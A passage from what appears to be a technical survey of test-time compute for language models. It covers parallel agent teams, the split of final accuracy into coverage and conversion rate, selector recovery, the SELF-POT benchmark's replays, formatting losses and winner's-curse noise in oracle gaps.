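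Sharing slows a team down at first, and in the digit task the team trailed for about an hour. Park and colleagues divided one agent's action budget among five teammates on LP85 and another game, and the team did worse than the single agent.

Large teams lose some of the benefit. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 100 agents for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, using the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The largest gain was on a long mathematical formalisation, where the score rose from 19.0 to 54.8 out of 100. They also ran a single team of 100 on four of the tasks, and it scored below the best of the ten small teams on all four. Its members tended to copy one another and settle on one solution, much as a single run gets trapped in the attractors that Rance and colleagues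 describe.

Wang, Chen and colleagues model the trade-off by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. If a team of $k$ agents scores $\mu_k$ on average with standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the expected best result from $B$ agents is

$$V_k(B) = \mu_k + \sigma_k\, a_{B/k},$$

where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. On a graph classification task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The model got the direction of the difference right on 9 of the 12 tasks. A single team of 100 is one draw, and $a_1$ is zero, so it gets nothing from the variation between runs.

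On the same classification task, doubling a lone agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, whereas pairing two agents for 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points. Teams in which one agent assigned the work and the others could report only to it scored below separate agents on all three tasks compared.

Park and colleagues found no benefit from sharing on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Sonnet 4.6 solved 52.5% in one attempt and 60.7% as a team of two, while two separate attempts covered 62.4%. The comparison favours the separate attempts, because a task counts as covered if either attempt passes the benchmark's tests, while the team submits only one result. The agents also had no reliable way to measure progress, since the tests run only after the work ends. One task asked for the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, but the check available to the agents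 confirmed only that they had found an eigenvalue.

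## Does the gap point to poor exploration or poor selection?

A large gap between coverage and final accuracy usually points to poor selection, because a perfect selector would close it. Low coverage points to poor exploration, or to problems beyond the model's ability. The size of the gap isn't enough to identify the cause, because it changes with the number of attempts. Part of the gap can also occur because a system has a correct output but returns no answer.

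### Coverage times conversion

When a system returns one of its own outputs, it can only be right on a covered problem. Final accuracy therefore splits exactly into two factors:

$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{conversion rate}.$$

The conversion rate is the share of covered problems for which the system returns a correct answer. In the earlier table of five problems with five outputs each, the outputs cover four problems. The majority vote gets three of those four right, so final accuracy is 80% × 75% = 60%. Returning the last output gets two of the four right, so final accuracy is 80% × 50% = 40%.

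Another useful number is the share of a system's failures that had no correct output, $(1-\text{coverage})/(1-\text{final accuracy})$, since no selector can fix those. The table below gives both numbers for three results from earlier sections (Brown and colleagues on MATH, Yue and Qu on geometry, and a majority vote in Hu's test on GPQA) and for a new one from *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight fixes for each of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Model judges then rejected weak fixes and compared the rest in pairs to pick one.

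| Model and task | Outputs per problem | Coverage | Final accuracy | Conversion rate | Failures with no correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with extra training, hard geometry | 16 | 68.9% | 38.0% | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, GPQA Diamond | 5 | 50.7% | 46.0% | 91% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 79.0% | 76.4% | 97% | 89% |

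On MATH, coverage is high and the gap is large, so nearly all the room for improvement is in selection. On GPQA, coverage is low and a perfect selector would add less than five points, so the model needs to produce correct answers to more questions. The geometry system's failures are split evenly between exploration and selection. The software system already selects a correct fix for nearly every problem it covers, so most of the remaining improvement depends on writing better fixes.

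Low coverage alone doesn't show that the outputs were too alike, because the model may be unable to solve the remaining problems. A simple check is to draw more outputs. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues increased the number of fixes per bug from 8 to 16, coverage rose only from 79.0% to 79.2%. More attempts of the same kind would barely raise coverage here, but a different prompt or model might.

### Why the size of the gap is not enough

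With a ten-point gap between coverage and final accuracy, a system gives the correct final answer on 89% of the problems it covers when coverage is 95%, but on only 33% when coverage is 15%.

The gap also grows with the budget, even if the selector stays the same. When Yue and Qu's system went from 8 to 16 outputs per problem, coverage rose from 60.3% to 68.9%, but final accuracy only rose from 37.9% to 38.0%. The gap grew from 22 points to 31 and the conversion rate fell from 63% to 55%, though the selector was no worse. The extra outputs mostly covered problems on which correct answers are rare. Reports of a conversion rate should therefore include the number of outputs per problem.

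A small gap can also be a bad sign. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, coverage and final accuracy are both zero, so there is no gap.

Bay and Yearick describe the gap as the solvable problems whose correct answer the vote fails to return, but the generator affects the gap as well as the selection method. Yue and Qu sorted the covered geometry problems by how many of the 16 outputs were correct. Their weighted vote returned the right answer on 4.9% of the problems with one correct output, 13.5% of those with two, and 75.6% of those with three or more. Best-of-N did better on problems with one or two correct outputs (14.8% and 26.6%) and worse on those with three or more (67.7%).

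Some of this pattern could arise because problems with few correct outputs are harder to judge. But when Yue and Qu reran the generator with another random seed, 75 problems moved between the groups, and on those problems the vote was 24.7 points more accurate when the correct answer appeared at least three times. A generator that found the answer three times in 16 instead of once would have closed much of the gap with no change to the selector. So a large gap shows that a perfect selector would be enough to close it, but not that the selector is the easiest part to improve.

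### How much of the available gain a selector recovers

The conversion rate can make a useless selector look good. If GPT-5.4 nano writes a single fix, it repairs 67.0% of the bugs, so a system that generated eight fixes and returned one without looking would still convert about 85% of the problems it covered. Sunkaraneni and colleagues instead measure the share of the available gain that the selector recovers:

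$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{final accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{\text{coverage} - \text{baseline}},$$

where the baseline is single-attempt accuracy. Returning a fix without looking scores zero and a perfect selector scores one. Their judges recovered 9.4 of the 12 available points, or 78%. On the two hardest levels of MATH, another model's accuracy went from 48.8% with one attempt to 71.2% with selection, against 75.0% coverage, a recovery of 85%. On formal proofs it was 43%, from 19.5% to 25.0% with coverage at 32.3%, and chance could account for that gain.

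Recovery also falls when a selector replaces a correct first answer with a wrong one. In Hu's programming test, the better model judge picked a correct program on 59% of the problems where the first program was wrong and another was right. Subtracting the problems where it replaced a correct first program with a wrong one leaves a recovery of 30%.

The share of the available gain that a selector recovers depends heavily on the baseline. Yue and Qu's weighted vote recovered 12.5% of the gain measured from majority vote, but 31% measured from single-attempt accuracy on the same outputs. The baseline also matters in *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026), which combined seven models and weighted each model's vote by how reliable it had been on other questions. This selector reached 96.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for a plain vote and 99.8% coverage, so it recovered 68% of the available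 gain over the plain vote. But the best single model already scored 95.3%, and measured from there the selector recovered only 20%. The coverage figure is also inflated, because the questions had four options and seven models guessing at random would cover 87% of them.

Recovery becomes unstable when coverage is barely above the baseline. Over three runs on GPQA, Hu's majority vote got ten fewer questions right, out of 594, than the first answers did. The vote could have gained at most 18 questions, so its recovery was −56%.

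### A benchmark that tracks where answers go missing

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, SELF-POT, to find the stage at which a system loses a correct answer. It has 350 tasks, made up of 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems from the contest site AtCoder, 160 everyday tasks from AppWorld and 30 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. They finalized the tasks before running any of the methods. They tested five low-cost reasoning models and had a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, answer each task once for comparison.

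The budget rule covers everything a system does. Each kind of task has an allowance $B$ for a single answer, 131,072 output tokens for mathematics and programming and 393,216 for an agent's whole run. A method with multiplier $m$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tau(c_t) \le mB,$$

where $\tau(c_t)$ is the number of reasoning and answer tokens in model call $c_t$. Calls to a judge count, so a system can't get its selection for free. The rule sets a maximum, and most runs stop well short of it.

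In Parallel@2, the model makes two attempts, and a rule that uses no tokens picks between them. For programs, the rule picks the attempt that passes more of the public examples in the problem statement. For mathematics, it takes a majority vote, with ties going to the earlier answer. In Parallel@4, the model makes three attempts, then uses the fourth share of the budget to act as a judge, reading all three and picking one. The number in each name is therefore the number of budget shares, including any used for judging.

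On programming, Parallel@2 solved every task that single answers solved, plus 31 more across the five models. Parallel@4 had an additional attempt to choose from but scored 8.6 points lower than a single answer on average.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues kept the three programs from each Parallel@4 run and applied two other selection rules to them. The first uses the judge's choice, or the first finished program if the judge gives no usable choice. The second selects the program that passes the most public examples, without using the judge.

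| Model | Single answer | Covered by three programs | Judge | Judge, or first finished program | Public examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76 | 83 | 75 | 76 | 82 |
| GLM-5 | 66 | 88 | 55 | 78 | 87 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91 | 94 | 69 | 94 | 94 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 87 | 93 | 81 | 90 | 91 |
| Total of 500 | 419 | 457 | 376 | 437 | 453 |

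The judge's system lost 81 covered tasks. Returning a finished program whenever the judge failed recovered 61 of them, and choosing by public examples recovered 16 more, leaving four.

### Answers that the system never returned

Most of those 81 losses came from neither poor exploration nor poor selection. GLM-5 wrote a correct program for 88 tasks but submitted one for only 55. On six of the 33 lost tasks, the judge chose a wrong program. On the other 27, the judge's reply contained no valid choice, so under the original rules the system submitted nothing. The judge had to name its choice in a fixed format at the end of its reply, and a reply that broke the format or ran out of tokens counted as a failure, even when three finished programs were available.

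The clearest evidence comes from 359 tasks on which every program on record was correct. Any choice would have been right, yet the system with the judge solved only 315 of them, so on the other 44 it did not return an existing program. A reader who saw only coverage and final accuracy would conclude instead that GLM-5 is poor at judging programs. The simpler fix is to add a line of code that returns an existing program.

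In mathematics, by contrast, the same models failed mostly because none of their answers was correct. Qwen3-Next produced at least one correct answer on 38 of the 60 problems but returned a correct answer on only 30, one fewer than it solved with a single answer. On the other eight, the judge made a valid choice but picked a wrong answer. A majority vote over the same answers got 31. Across the five models, 209 of the 292 complete sets of three answers included a correct one. The judge with the fallback rule returned 186 correct answers and the vote returned 182, a difference small enough to be chance. In 83 of the judge's 106 failures, there was no correct answer to choose, so better selection would add at most 23 successes on these problems.

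Even when a user knows which stage fails, switching to another model may be better and cheaper than repairing it. Using public examples to choose among GLM-5's programs solved 87 of the 100 tasks at about 31 cents each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 with a single answer at about 1.3 cents each.

Formatting can also make a correct answer unusable before it reaches the selector. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, define "selectable coverage", which counts a problem only if a correct output is also complete, readable by the software and in the form the selector requires. They added a step between the generator and the selector that finishes incomplete answers, converts them to the required form and removes leftover text. With the selector unchanged, a small model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 5.6% to 19.2%.

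Random guessing on these four-option questions would score 25%, so the starting figure mostly shows how often the small model failed to give a readable letter. Some of the gain from the repairs comes from calling the generator again to finish answers, and Ma and colleagues did not match total compute. On MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice set, the repairs raised coverage but lowered final accuracy by 0.85 points.

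A formatting failure can look like poor exploration or poor selection, depending on how the experimenter grades the outputs. If the grader can't parse a correct answer, it counts the output as wrong, and coverage falls. If the grader can parse it but the selector can't, the conversion rate falls. It helps to read a few dozen failed outputs before blaming exploration or selection.

### Changing the selector on the same outputs

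The most direct way to test selection is to keep the outputs and replace the selector, as in the SELF-POT replays. Sunkaraneni and colleagues did this with eight fixes per bug from Qwen3.6-27B, which covered 79.2% of SWE-bench Verified. For the same fixes, giving the judge access to the code repository as well raised final accuracy from 67.0% to 69.6% and recovery from 24% to 40%.

The judge's accuracy on individual comparisons was still low. Given one correct and one incorrect fix, it preferred the correct one about 54% of the time without the repository and 59% with it, counting a tie as half. In theory, repetition can make up for that. If a judge is right with probability $\tfrac12+\sigma$ and each vote is independent, a majority of $r$ votes is wrong with probability at most

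$$e^{-2r\sigma^2}.$$

Reducing this bound to 10% takes about 720 votes at 54% per-vote accuracy and 142 at 59%. But repeated votes by the same judge are not independent. In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, final accuracy was 75.5% with one vote per pair and 76.2% with three, and further judging added little.

A new selector can also do worse than the one it replaces. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to plan disaster-response work by connecting specialised tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment, into a workflow. The system chose among the plans using a structural check, a vote and a tie-break, and the researchers compared each plan with an expert-checked reference. Across 11 sets of plans for 183 tasks, the system lost between 18 and 34 covered tasks per set. The vote caused 265 of these losses, tie-breaks caused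 24 and the structural check caused none. The researchers then tried a model verifier that could read the tools' specifications. It corrected 90 of the vote's errors but overturned 175 of its correct choices.

Requiring an exact match with a reference plan could overstate this gap, since a different plan might work just as well. Chen and colleagues checked 60 of the plans that were chosen over a correct one, and 57 had real mistakes, such as a wrong tool or input.

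A selection rule that works well on one task may work poorly on another. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tests models on locating the right point to click on a screen. With eight samples, coverage was 5.1 to 11.0 points higher than the accuracy of a single answer. Choosing the most central of the eight points changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 points, because the correct point often appeared just once or twice. Centrality is therefore a poor guide here, but a selector that looked at the screen again might do better.

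### Changing the generator under the same selector

An experimenter can test exploration by making the outputs more varied while keeping their number and the selector the same. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with mathematics problems that have several distinct solution methods. GPT-5.2 proposed the methods, and a smaller model wrote several solutions with each. The researchers then assembled equal-sized sets of solutions that used one, two or four methods. Each method was equally likely to appear in every kind of set, so the average solution was equally good in all of them. The table shows accuracy with 16 solutions as the number of methods rises from one to four.

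| Model | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% → 64.9% | 67.0% → 72.7% | 81.7% → 86.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% → 57.4% | 46.5% → 54.9% | 69.3% → 77.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% → 71.6% | 72.6% → 78.8% | 83.9% → 89.2% |

More varied methods raised coverage, as one would expect from better exploration. But voted accuracy rose even more than coverage in all three models, so the conversion rate also rose, from 65% to 75% for Llama. The likely reason is that solutions using the same method tend to make the same mistakes, so varying the methods splits the wrong votes among more answers. Exploration therefore affects selection, and a gap that looks like poor selection may shrink when the generator uses more varied methods.

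Lee and colleagues chose problems on which this approach was most likely to work. Their filter kept only problems with at least three methods that a small model could carry out. About a third of the MATH training problems passed, compared with under 1% of grade-school problems and 49% of an olympiad set. When they trained a model to look for several methods, accuracy improved mainly on problems where the model could use the alternatives. The methods in the main test also came from a stronger model. GPT-4o-mini still gained when it proposed its own, though the gain for best-of-N with 16 solutions could have been due to chance.

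Other changes to the generator raise coverage more than accuracy. In the workflow study, GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 plans for each task and covered 139 of the 183 tasks, and the vote returned a correct plan for 121. With a different prompt and the same vote, coverage rose to 154 and correct choices to 129, so the gap grew from 18 tasks to 25 even though accuracy improved. Chen and colleagues had taken this prompt from a tree-search method that covered 153 tasks, so the method's better coverage came from the prompt, and the tree search added nothing measurable. With Qwen3.5-9B, the new prompt made no clear difference.

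Mixing models can raise coverage while lowering final accuracy. Yue and Qu replaced four of 16 outputs from Qwen3-8B with outputs from Qwen2.5-7B. Coverage rose from 80.3% to 81.0%, while the accuracy of the best selector they tried fell from 59.3% to 57.9%. They used only 81 problems, so neither change is large enough to rely on.

The usual ways of measuring how much outputs differ, such as the cosine similarity that Gu and colleagues used to compare revisions with independent attempts, partly reflect wording, so they measure exploration imperfectly. Lee and colleagues found that rewording a solution could make two solutions with the same method score as less similar than two with different methods. Similarity scores could distinguish a set with one method from a set with two, but were much less reliable at distinguishing two methods from three. Gu and colleagues' scores are therefore good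 evidence that revisions resemble one another, but weaker evidence of how many different methods the model tried.

### Noise and lucky answers

An estimated gap can appear even when there is nothing to gain from better selection. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained five copies of one vision-language model on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed. They drew 16 responses from each copy for each of 240 Geometry3K test problems. They measured thresholded coverage, Cover@τ, counting a problem as covered if a copy answers it correctly at least 10% of the time. Their oracle chooses the best copy for each problem, whereas the perfect selector in the other studies chooses the best output.

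The oracle's coverage was 11.3 points higher than the best single copy's, but most of that gap appears to come from chance rather than from the copies having learned to solve different problems. Cakiroglu and colleagues shuffled the recorded results among the five copies, separately for each problem, which removed any real difference between the copies. The gap was still 9.6 points on average.

The cause is a winner's curse, in which choosing the highest estimate also means choosing the luckiest. Suppose all five copies solve a problem 8% of the time, below the 10% threshold. With 16 responses per copy, a copy appears to reach the threshold if at least two are correct, which happens 37% of the time. At least one of the five copies appears to reach it 90% of the time.

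The remedy is to choose on one half of the data and score on the other. When Cakiroglu and colleagues chose the best copy on eight responses and scored it on the other eight, the gap fell to 2.0 points. With 64 fresh responses per copy, the estimated gap was 5.8 points, but shuffling alone produced a gap of 4.7 points. A small real advantage may still exist, because with 16 responses their tests would detect a true gap of about five points only half the time.

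Coverage over a saved set of outputs doesn't have this bias, because it counts outputs that have already proved correct. The bias arises when someone estimates success rates from a few samples and then picks the model, prompt or selector that looks best for each problem. It also arises when someone picks the best of ten selectors on the same problems used to report its accuracy. Yang and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and task only once, so chance could also explain a difference of a few tasks between two methods.

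Lucky answers have the opposite effect and make the selector look worse than it is. Coverage includes right answers reached by invalid reasoning, so a careful selector that rejects such a solution appears to have failed. This could matter a lot on the hard geometry problems, where GPT-5.4 found valid support for very few of the correct answers it checked. Correct guesses also raise coverage on multiple-choice questions, so a large gap there should be compared with the coverage expected from guessing.

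### Agents whose plans never ran

For agent tasks, there may be no coverage figure to use in the identity. In SELF-POT's parallel methods for agents, the model drafts two or four plans after first observing the environment, picks one and carries out only that plan. Nobody knows whether the other plans would have worked, so neither coverage nor the conversion rate can be calculated, and a failure could come from poor plans, a poor choice or poor execution.

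On the 160 AppWorld errands, Flash solved 78 with no planning stage, 82 when it chose between two plans and 81 when it chose among four. The other models gained little or got worse. GPT-OSS fell from 15 errands to 3 with either number of plans, and MiniMax fell from 19 to 1 with two plans and 0 with four. Most of these runs never reached a usable choice between plans, so the drops don't show that choosing between plans is a bad idea. MiniMax failed to produce a usable plan or choice on 159 of the 160 errands, and GPT-OSS failed on 117 with two plans.

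Researchers can measure coverage for agents when each attempt produces something a test can grade. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' experiment, for example, each of the eight software fixes per bug was a finished patch. To measure coverage on errands in apps, researchers would have to carry out every plan in its own fresh copy of the environment. SELF-POT's rules forbid this because its agents, like an assistant working in a real inbox, must continue from the actions they have already taken.
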